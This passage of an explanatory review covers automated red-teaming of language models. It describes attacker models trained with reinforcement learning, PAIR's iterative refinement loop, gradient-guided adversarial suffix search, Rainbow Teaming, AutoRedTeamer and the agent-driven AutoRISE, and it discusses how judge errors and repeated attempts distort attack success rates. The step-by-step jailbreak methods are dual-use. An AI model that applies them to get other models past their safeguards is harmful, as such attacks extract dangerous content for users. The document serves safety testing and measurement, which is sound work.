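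This is weak evidence that GPT-3 produced more false statements, because the classifiers used to train the attacker also measured its success. They identified only 44% of the false statements in a set held out from training. The attacker converged on prompts about US politics, a subject that rarely came up in the labelled statements. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers had learned something general about falsehood. But many of the published completions are too garbled to be true or false, so the attacker may have converged on a subject that the classifiers often mislabel.

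The comparison with other classifiers is more convincing. When the researchers trained classifiers on an existing collection of true and false claims, the attacker got 95% of completions marked as false, but the text was abusive and violent and mostly made no factual claim. When the researchers used ChatGPT instead of people to label the 20,000 statements, its labels matched the human ones only 54% of the time, and the resulting attacker produced abuse and strings that looked like computer code. Human labels for the target's own statements seem to have made the classifiers harder to fool, though not reliable.

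These experiments also showed that an attacker trained without a reward for variety can end up repeating itself. In the test with GPT-3, 61 of 100 prompts sampled from such an attacker were identical. In a separate test, Casper and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 produce toxic text. The full method raised the toxic share of GPT-2's output from under 1% to 31%. Without the variety reward, the attacker wrote little except "would" and "you" and drew no toxic replies.

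### Goals that were absent from training

All these attackers need more training, or at least a new prompt, before they can pursue a different kind of harm. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from Nvidia in April 2026, tests how well a single attacker handles new goals. The attacker starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Unlike OpenAI's attacker, Qwen3-8B had been through safety training, but it still learned to write attacks.

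For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples of the goal, possible ways to disguise a request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The attacker received one example and one disguise at a time and wrote an attack. It scored 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, and −0.2 for output that did not follow the required format.

On the training goals, which included insults, threats and sexually explicit text, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B without the extra training. The researchers then tested it on goals that were not used in its training. Most of these related to software, such as getting a model to write malware or recommend code packages that don't exist. The attacker succeeded 29% of the time on these new goals, compared with 21% for the untrained model. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38%.

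The attacker can therefore transfer some of its skill to new harms, but the gain is much smaller than on familiar ones. The 85% and 29% are not directly comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals and simple detection programs judged the new ones. The malware detector, for instance, checked only whether a reply contained code, and it missed some programming languages. Every attacker scored zero on some goals because the detector tested for something slightly different from what the attacks were meant to produce. Longer training improved the attacker on familiar goals but made it worse on some new ones, which suggests that it was specialising.

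The researchers trained each attacker against one model and tested it on both Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3. Attackers trained against other models transferred better to Qwen than to Gemma on familiar goals, but this difference did not appear on new goals.

Successful attacks from the trained attackers were still, on average, slightly less varied than those from the untrained model. Adding a reward for variety led to more varied attacks and more successes on new goals in one setup, but in another it made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

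### Training the attacker, defender and judge together

If the target never changes, an attacker can keep earning rewards from the same weakness. In 2022, Perez and colleagues suggested training the attacker and target together, so that each round of attacks would lead to repairs and the next round would have to find a different weakness. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) does this and also trains the judge. It starts with three copies of the same Qwen3 model and updates them in turn.

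The attacker rewrites harmful requests so that a model is more likely to answer them. It earns points for succeeding against the current defender and several other models, and for keeping the original meaning. It loses points for rewrites that resemble its earlier successes. The defender loses a point for an unsafe reply, gets nothing for a plain refusal, and gains a point for a reply that is both safe and helpful, which discourages it from refusing everything. The judge is trained to tell these three kinds of reply apart, using labels that other AI models vote on, so the system needs almost no human labelling.

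After 16 rounds, the success rate of the largest attacker, with 14 billion parameters, had risen against all three test models: from 22% to 68% against Qwen3-8B, from 13% to 32% against a DeepSeek model of the same size, and from 60% to 90% against Nvidia's Nemotron Nano. The 14-billion-parameter defender also improved, and after 10 rounds its share of unsafe replies on JailbreakBench, a fixed set of harmful requests, had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6%. The defender's scores on reasoning, coding and mathematics tests hardly changed.

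The judges were less consistent. The largest was right about 98% of the time at the end of training, but the 8-billion-parameter judge reached only 64% and the smallest 56%. A system built from the smaller models would therefore train its attacker and defender on many wrong verdicts.

Tan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They tested the resulting attackers on Nemotron Nano, which is easy to attack, and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is much harder.

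| How the attacker trained | Diversity | Success against Nemotron Nano | Success against Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the defender and judge, and a penalty for repetition | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| With the defender and judge only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| With the penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| With neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker trained without either joint training or the penalty looks best when tested only on Nemotron Nano. It had learned almost only one kind of attack, which worked nearly every time on that model and almost never on Llama. Joint training increased variety more than the penalty did, probably because the attacker is no longer rewarded for repeating an attack once the defender learns to resist it.

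These results suggest that variety helps an attacker succeed against more than one model, although 6.6% is a low success rate. They don't show whether the attacker would work on a model it wasn't trained against. Its training targets included other Llama models, and it's unclear from the paper's main text whether they also included any of the test models. All the test models were also small, at about 8 billion parameters, so the attacker's success rate against a leading commercial system could be very different.

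## How do automated methods adapt their attacks to a target?

An attacker model trained against one target may do badly against another. Software can also adjust its attacks during a test, using each reply to choose the next attempt. This is called adaptive testing, whereas in static testing the software sends attacks from a prewritten list regardless of the replies.

### Replaying a fixed list

Nvidia's free tool garak mostly does static testing. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled it on Nmap, a program that scans computer networks. Each of garak's probes sends prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness, such as recommending software packages that don't exist. A detector then checks the replies. Some detectors look for telltale phrases, others are classifiers, and the one for invented packages looks up each package in a public catalogue. Another component can paraphrase,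 translate or encode the prompts before garak sends them.

The download page *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* listed more than 190 probes for NVIDIA's tool in December 2026. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt, which helps it catch failures that happen only some of the time.

Like a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts is useful for comparing two versions of a product. But a target that refuses one wording may comply with another that is not on the list. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that following a set plan can make an audit brittle and limits how much of the input space it covers. They therefore added an adaptive probe to garak, in which an attacker model converses with the target. They trained the attacker on conversations that had led other models to fail.

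### What feedback adds

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that nearly isolates the value of feedback. The researchers started with about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics collected by other researchers. On each trial, software chose a request and some tactics, an attacker model turned them into an attack, and a classifier judged the target's reply. One version of the software chose at random, while the other used a small neural network to choose the most promising of 500 random combinations and updated the network after every verdict.

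Over 10,000 trials, the adaptive version raised the success rate from 25% to 57% against Mistral 7B, from 9% to 45% against Llama 3 70B, and from 18% to 56% against Llama 3.3 70B. Both versions had the same ingredients, attacker and number of trials, so the difference comes from using the classifier's verdicts. Some of the gain could be false, because the network may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

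These figures are for a setting that strongly favoured combinations like those that had already worked. With more exploration, they were only 36%, 16% and 25%. An attacker that adapts during a test therefore faces the same trade-off between success and variety as one that learns in training.

### Refinement by an attacker model

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It needs a goal, an attacker model, a judge, and black-box access to a target. The attacker's system prompt contains the goal and tells it to use role-play, an appeal to authority or a logical argument. PAIR then repeats four steps:

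1. The attacker writes a prompt, with a note on how it improves on the previous one.
2. The target replies to that prompt alone, with no record of earlier attempts.
3. The judge decides whether the reply meets the goal.
4. If it does not, the software adds the prompt, reply and verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again.

PAIR runs 30 series of attempts, called streams, for each goal. Each stream ends when an attempt succeeds or after three failures, so PAIR sends the target at most 90 prompts per goal.

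Suppose the electricity supplier uses PAIR to test whether its bot will reveal a full account number. PAIR's judge gives only a yes or a no, but this example uses scores from 1 to 10 to make the process easier to follow. In one stream, the bot flatly refuses the first message, which scores 1. The attacker notes that the request may have been refused because it was so direct, so the second message uses a pretext. The bot explains what account numbers are for but doesn't give one, which scores 3. The attacker keeps the pretext and asks a narrower question. The bot gives the last four digits of a number, which scores 6. The stream has now used its three attempts and ends without success, while the other 29 continue. A yes-or-no judge would have marked all three replies as failures, leaving the attacker to infer its progress from the replies alone.

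Chao and colleagues tried PAIR on 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 88% of them against the open model Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but on at most 4% against Llama 2 and two early Claude models. Successful attacks on Vicuna took 10 queries on average. The true success rates may be higher, because in a comparison with expert labels on 100 examples, the judge missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless replies.

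It is less clear how much of this success came from refinement. Most successful streams succeeded on the first or second attempt, and the first attempt has no feedback to use. Trying many different openings can also work without refinement. If each fresh attempt had a 2% chance of working, 90 of them would produce at least one success 84% of the time. But easy requests tend to succeed early with any method, so the early successes don't show that refinement is useless on hard requests. In a separate test, removing the attacker's notes on its own progress lowered the success rate from 93% to 87%. Very long streams did worse because the attacker got stuck in a loop.

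### Searching over tokens

PAIR's attacks read like ordinary messages. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, instead searched for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request, and the string did not have to mean anything. The search needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to change. Its objective is to make this loss as small as possible:

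L(x) = −log p(t|x).

Here x is the request with the added string, and t is an opening line in which the model agrees to help. If the model gives that opening a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and if it gives it 90%, the loss is 0.1. The opening serves as a proxy for a harmful reply, because a model that begins by agreeing will probably continue. Using this proxy also means the researchers don't have to specify a single correct answer to each request. They can add up the losses over many requests and several models to look for a universal jailbreak, one string that works on all of them. The search ends after a fixed number of rounds.

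Zou and colleagues got Vicuna to give harmful replies to 99 of 100 requests. Strings they found using open models also worked on commercial models they could not inspect, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

The method takes a lot of computation. When Chao and colleagues ran it, each request took about 256,000 queries and nearly two hours on a specialised chip, compared with 34 seconds for PAIR. The strings are also easy to detect. A filter that blocks improbable sequences of words cut the method's success against Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. This was a static test, because the researchers reused attacks they had found without the filter. A new search with the filter in place might have done better.

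### Keeping the best attack of each kind

A developer usually needs to know about many weaknesses, but PAIR stops at the first success for each goal. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) collects varied attacks by filling in a grid. In the main experiment, the grid crossed ten kinds of harm with ten attack styles, and each of the 100 cells held the best attack so far for one combination, such as fraud and role-play. The method requires these two lists, a model to rewrite attacks, a judge, and black-box access to the target.

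In each round, the software picks an attack from the grid at random and chooses a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell, changing first the type of harm and then the style. If the result is too similar to the original, the software discards it. Otherwise, the software sends it to the target, and the judge compares the target's reply with the reply to the cell's current attack. If the new reply is more harmful, the new attack replaces the current one. The search ends after 2,000 rounds.

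The judge compares replies instead of scoring them, partly because once an attack has the top score, a better one can't score higher. Moving attacks between cells also helps, because an attack that works for one harm may need only small changes to work for another. The method found fewer successful attacks when the researchers confined rewriting to a single cell or wrote every attack from scratch.

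After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, as judged by GPT-4. Without the filter for similar attacks, the rate rose to 99%, but the attacks repeated each other much more. Their Self-BLEU score, on the same 0 to 100 scale as before, rose from 42 to 79.

Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on 100 specific harmful requests, using the same model to write both methods' attacks. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 requests and PAIR on 11, and Rainbow Teaming's attacks were more varied. Under a second classifier, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on only 7 requests and PAIR on 1.

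The same paper gives clear evidence that static tests can overstate a model's safety. The researchers ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2 and retrained the model to refuse the attacks from 12 of the runs. When they replayed the attacks from the other three runs, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the resulting attacks worked. Retraining had more than halved the success rate, but the replayed attacks made the improvement look far larger.

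### From prompts to strategies

In all these methods, people set the procedure and the software searches for prompts. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out that automated methods differ in what they keep for reuse, which affects whether feedback from one task can help with another. PAIR keeps nothing when it moves to a new goal, and Rainbow Teaming keeps prompts. Newer systems keep strategies, tools or whole programs.

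*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two agents. One of them searches for recent papers on jailbreaks, rates them for novelty and reported results, and proposes attacks, some of which combine ideas from several papers. It writes each attack as a program, tries it on a sample of harmful requests, and revises the program if the success rate is below 30%. The researchers gave it four attacks that people had devised, and it added eight more.

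The second agent attacks the target. It has a memory of how often each attack has worked, alone and in combination, how many queries each one took, and what succeeded on similar requests. For each request, it uses these records to choose the next attack, and it can apply several in succession.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system and four other methods on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several branches of refinements, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies described in words. The last two columns count calls to any language model, including the attacker.

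| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls per request | Calls in preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% | 25–27 | None |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% | 632–762 | None |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 16% | 71% | 0% | 4 | 6,000 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% | 3–258 | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% | 9–16 | 82 |

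In the paper's own figures, AutoDAN-Turbo had a higher success rate than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o and the same rate on Mixtral, although the paper states that AutoRedTeamer had the highest rate on every model. AutoRedTeamer's clearest advantage was on Claude, where no other method in the table exceeded 5%. Its preparation took only 82 calls, partly because the agent drew on papers by researchers whose work isn't included in that count.

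Rainbow Teaming did far worse here than in its own paper, but the targets and the task both differ. In the original experiment, GPT-4 counted any unsafe reply as a success, whereas HarmBench requires the target to carry out a specific request.

Adding the agent's own attacks to those devised by people raised the system's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B from 75% to 82%. With the agent's attacks alone, the system succeeded 78% of the time.

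### A coding agent that edits the attack program

AutoRedTeamer can add attacks to its library, but people wrote the code that selects and combines them. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a Microsoft paper, includes that code in the search as well. A single program determines how AutoRISE writes attacks, which techniques it mixes and which attacks each target receives. A coding agent, Claude Code, edits this program. A harness, separate software that the agent may not change, runs the program for five minutes and scores the results. The agent keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the previous version. It also reads a breakdown of the results and records in a notebook why it thinks the edit helped or hurt.

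The score is

S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harms covered + targets covered),

where each term runs from 0 to 1. Success counts for most, and an edit that lowers the success rate by 10 points would have to raise diversity by 60 points to make up for it. Three models from different companies judge each reply, and a majority decides. Their verdicts agreed with human labels about 90% of the time on 1,100 examples. An earlier set of judging instructions had produced many false successes, because the judges counted replies that merely discussed a harmful topic.

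Gautam and colleagues tested whether editing the program helps by running three versions for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. The average success rate over the last 13 cycles was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add techniques described in words, and 79% when it could change anything in the program. The best single cycles of the last two versions were much closer, at 83% and 85%, so full freedom mainly helped the agent sustain a high rate. The test used one target and apparently one run of each version, so chance could explain some of the gap.

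The main experiment had two runs. The Standard run attacked four models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, for 36 cycles. The Frontier run attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which are harder to break, for 150 cycles. Together the runs cost $116 and took about 15.4 hours. The researchers saved a list of 200 successful attacks from each run and tried both lists on 11 models, five of which neither run had attacked. They then compared the two lists with eight existing ones. The table shows success rates on the five held-out models for the two new lists and the two strongest existing lists.

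| Held-out model | JBDistill-Bench | WildJailbreak | AutoRISE, Standard | AutoRISE, Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.0% | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 33.4% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.6% | 11.8% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.6% | 28.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.0% | 22.3% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The paper's headline result is that the Standard list averaged 40.0%, 17 points above JBDistill-Bench's 23.0%. Much of the gap comes from GPT-4.1 mini, a close relative of a model that the Standard run had attacked. Without it, the gap is 8.5 points (28.0% against 19.5%). On Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, at least one existing list did better than the Standard list. The Frontier list has a lower average but did well on a wider range of models, and it may be the better result.

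The experiment also doesn't test whether AutoRISE would find more than other adaptive methods, such as PAIR and AutoRedTeamer, if each could search against the same target. The researchers sent every list to the held-out models unchanged, so the 17 points show only that AutoRISE's search produced a better fixed list than earlier efforts had.

In the Frontier run, the techniques in the starting program succeeded only 1–2% of the time. The agent then added two new techniques, one for each target, which produced 97% of the run's successes. When the researchers repeated these attacks, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

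Coding agents can improve gradient-guided attacks too. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that start with 33 published algorithms, then write and test new ones within a fixed computing budget. Against an open OpenAI model that screens messages for other models, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests, compared with 48% for the best published one. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and the agents did much worse when they started with only one of them. *Claudini* argues that developers should have to test any defence against attacks that agents have tailored to it, because static benchmarks overstate how well defences work.

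AutoRISE can keep an edit that makes no difference if its five-minute run happens to go well. *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. Its attacker has seven attack methods, six of them from earlier work, and a short plain-language document on which to try and when. The system studies successes and failures on one set of cases and proposes changes to the document, but adopts them only if they raise the success rate on a separate set. It credits each success to the last method the attacker used, so that frequent use alone doesn't make a method look effective. People can also read the document to see what the system has learned, which is harder with long logs of past attacks.

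### Comparing the methods

The methods count their effort in different units, so the third column of this table gives only a rough idea of cost.

| Method | Access needed | Queries or effort | Can a person read the attacks? | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak's static probes | Black-box | Up to thousands of prompts per run, five replies to each | Mostly; some are encoded | Wide, but fixed in advance |
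| PAIR | Black-box | At most 90 queries per goal | Yes | Low; it stops at one success per goal |
| Gradient-guided search | White-box, at least to a similar model | About 256,000 queries per goal | No | Low; it looks for one string that works |
| Rainbow Teaming | Black-box | 2,000 rounds for 100 attacks | Yes | High, within the harms and styles that people chose |
| AutoRedTeamer | Black-box | 9–16 model calls per request, plus 82 in preparation | Mostly; some are encoded | Higher than PAIR's |
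| AutoRISE | Black-box | 36 or 150 five-minute cycles, $41 or $75 | Partly; some are in cipher | Rewarded, but two techniques dominated the Frontier run |

The choice of method depends on the tester's access to the model and what the tester needs. The electricity supplier has no access to its rented model's weights, so it could use gradient-guided search only on a similar open model, in the hope that the attacks it finds also work on the rented one. PAIR would suit the supplier's test, which targets a single forbidden outcome. A developer that needs varied examples for retraining would get more from Rainbow Teaming.

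### Results that no longer describe current models

Most of the success rates in this section come from tests on models that developers have since replaced. These include PAIR's 48% on GPT-4 and 73% on Gemini Pro, the 84% from gradient-guided search, and Rainbow Teaming's 92% on Llama 2. AutoRedTeamer's results on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more recent, but those models are also from an earlier generation.

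In Gautam and colleagues' tests, none of the eight existing lists succeeded more than 1.4% of the time on GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. Some of these lists consist of plain harmful requests, so their failure shows only that the models refuse when asked directly. But the lists of disguised attacks did no better. AutoRISE's Frontier list succeeded 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 12.2% on GPT-5.4. These rates are low, but several times higher than those of any older list.

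The near-zero rates for PAIR and Rainbow Teaming come from replaying old prompts, so they don't show that the methods no longer work. Researchers can run both again with a stronger attacker model and a current target. The old figures don't predict how well the methods would do, and even their ranking could change. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, AutoDAN-Turbo did worse than PAIR, although it had beaten PAIR on the other three models.

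## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate depends on both the model and the test conditions, including how many attempts each goal gets, who judges the replies, and what instructions the attackers receive. The same model can look safe in one study and easy to break in another, so comparing two models or two attack methods means little unless the other test conditions match.

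### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Suppose that 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. To conclude that the new treatment is better, a doctor must believe that the result would hold for other patients and that survival is a good measure of success. The comparison would be invalid if survival meant living for two years in the new treatment group but three years in the standard group.

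Researchers also use the results of a red-teaming study to estimate the more general probability that attacks of a certain kind succeed. To define that probability, they have to specify the criteria for success, the range of harmful requests an attacker might make, and conditions such as the attacker's access and the target's settings. They also need a rule for combining several attempts at one request into a single result. Two success rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and both studies measured them accurately.

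One published comparison did not meet the first of these conditions. Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 and reported success rates of 31% for gradient-guided search and 89% for a simpler method that varied the settings for sampling replies. The gradient-guided search spent 500 steps improving a string of tokens for each request and then collected one reply. The simpler method collected 392 replies to each request, 8 at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If a request has only a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply, 392 tries will produce at least one 98% of the time, so the two success rates don't show which attack is better.

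Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of this experiment, collecting 49 replies at every setting to each of 100 harmful requests. Most of the settings' apparent effect came from the repeated tries. About 20% of single replies were harmful at almost every setting except the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but they raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which can be enough to make a success likely within 49 tries.

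Repeating a plain harmful request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, which had about 50 tries at each request, with plain harmful requests sent once. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests and the plain requests on 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%. A new attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat plain requests that also get 50.

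Some of those plain requests were also barely harmful, which breaks the second condition. A model that answers such requests has not necessarily failed. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which they said OpenAI prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in that category. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline.

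Even tests of what is nominally one model can have different targets, and so produce different refusal rates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants built on the same underlying model with different safeguards. An early variant, with the external biological classifiers switched off, refused almost none of the requests from a benchmark on evading screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

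### One attempt or a hundred

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, reports the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. In November 2026, the chance for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons was 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%.

A real attacker can try again. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is again

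1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For 100 attempts at chemical misuse, this gives 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 1 − 0.943¹⁰⁰, or about 99.7%, for Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon is four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to fail on a single attempt, but both look likely to fail at least once in 100 attempts.

These figures probably overstate what 100 repeats of an attack would achieve, because the 1.4% is an average and some attacks are much more likely to work than others. Repeating an attack adds nothing if it never works, and little if it usually works the first time. The table shows three invented collections of attacks, each with an average success rate of 1.4%, and the share of attacks in each that would succeed at least once.

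| How often the attacks work | After 1 attempt each | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack works 1.4% of the time | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| One in ten works 14% of the time, the rest never | 1.4% | 7.8% | 10% |
| One in fifty works 70% of the time, the rest never | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The formula describes only the first row. Each equal increase in p adds less to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ than the one before, so a few attacks with a high p cannot make up for many with a p near zero. The average over attacks with unequal p is therefore always lower than the formula's result for their average p.

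An attacker who picked a new attack at random from the collection each time would do better. Each pick would have a 1.4% chance of success, so the formula would again give the right answer, 76%. But an attacker usually wants one particular thing, and if the target refuses that request under almost every attack, switching attacks won't help much.

In other ways, the formula underestimates the attacker's chances. It treats attempts as independent, but a capable attacker learns from each refusal, so the fiftieth attempt may be better than the first. The attacker can also switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several. The attacker succeeds by finding a vulnerable model before giving up or attracting the attention of security staff. The chances of that depend mostly on the weakest model within reach, so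 no single model's success rate can measure them.

In Gray Swan's public challenge in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308, or 2.8%, broke a model. Only 1,179 people, about 26%, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every message had a 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one success. Skill needn't explain the whole difference, because some of the people who never succeeded may have sent only a few messages. The success rate also varied by model, from 0.3% of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The overall 2.8% depends on who took part and how many messages went to each model.

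### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Even a judge that is nearly always right can badly distort a success rate. Suppose a target gives 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and an automated judge catches 90% of the harmful replies but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The judge flags 90 harmful replies and 198 harmless ones, so the reported success rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate of 1%, even though about 98% of the judge's labels are correct. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 99 times as many harmless replies as harmful ones.

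The problem gets worse as models improve. If the developer fixes the target so that only 10 replies in 10,000 are harmful, the same judge flags about 209 replies, of which about 200 are harmless. The true rate has fallen by 90%, but the reported rate has fallen only from 2.9% to 2.1%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average,

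reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange this to recover the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) gives the correct 1%. But when successes are rare, a small error in the estimate of how often the judge wrongly flags harmless replies can change the result a lot. If the researchers believed this rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, they would get 0.4%.

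A comparison between models can be unfair even when the same judge scores all of them, because the judge can make different mistakes on different models. Suppose that half of all attacks truly succeed against each of two models, and that the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model it catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so it reports a success rate of 60%. On the second it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge's error rates differ between the two.

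A judge's accuracy can depend on which model is being attacked. Researchers who attacked Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often mistook one of its safe ways of replying for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Accuracy can also depend on the type of attack, because some judges count made-up or irrelevant replies as successes, and attacks that use meaningless strings may produce more of these replies. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack.

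A software judge's verdicts can differ greatly from the labels they should match. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on conversations from an Amazon contest in which attackers tried to get malicious code, or explanations of how to do malicious things, out of AI coding assistants. People labelled some of the data, and code-analysis software labelled the rest. In the table, recall is the share of real violations that a judge caught, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. Recall divided by precision gives how many violations the judge would report for every real one.

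| Judge | Looking for | Recall | Precision | Reported per 100 real violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Malicious code | 98.8% | 62.5% | 158 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained for the task | Malicious code | 75.0% | 88.2% | 85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Malicious explanations | 76.8% | 67.5% | 114 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Malicious explanations | 66.9% | 84.6% | 79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Malicious explanations | 27.1% | 86.0% | 32 |

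The same set of explanations would therefore appear more than three times as dangerous with Mixtral as the judge as with Claude. Horal and colleagues used the retrained Llama 3.1 to judge code and Llama 3.3 to judge explanations. They preferred high precision because their software used the judges' verdicts to choose its next attack, and false successes would have skewed those choices.

The precision figures for explanations also come from a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless examples. Only 11% of the examples that Horal and colleagues collected were malicious. Llama 3.3 wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless explanations in the test. At that rate, its precision on the full collection would fall from 85% to about 41%, and the measured success rate would be 18% when the true rate was 11%.

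### A panel of judges

Several judges can outvote one that makes unusual mistakes. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used the red-teaming tool HackAgent to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. A scoring model guided most of the attack searches and flagged apparent successes. Five judges from five companies then reread these, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four called the reply harmful. The panel rejected 6% to 85% of the apparent successes, depending on the attack and the target.

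The judges disagreed a great deal about the 6,840 attempts they reread. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. With Gemini as the only judge, the study would have reported less than a third as many successes as with GPT-6 Astra Pro alone.

The voting rule also affected the results. Two of the attack methods, TAP (the branching search) and a single persuasive rewording of the request, ran in full against all three models. The table shows their combined success rates under four voting rules.

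| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 was the hardest to break under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 was slightly easier to break than Fable 5.1 when one judge's vote was enough to count an attack as a success, but much harder when all five judges had to agree. The comparison is also weaker because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a different attacker model.

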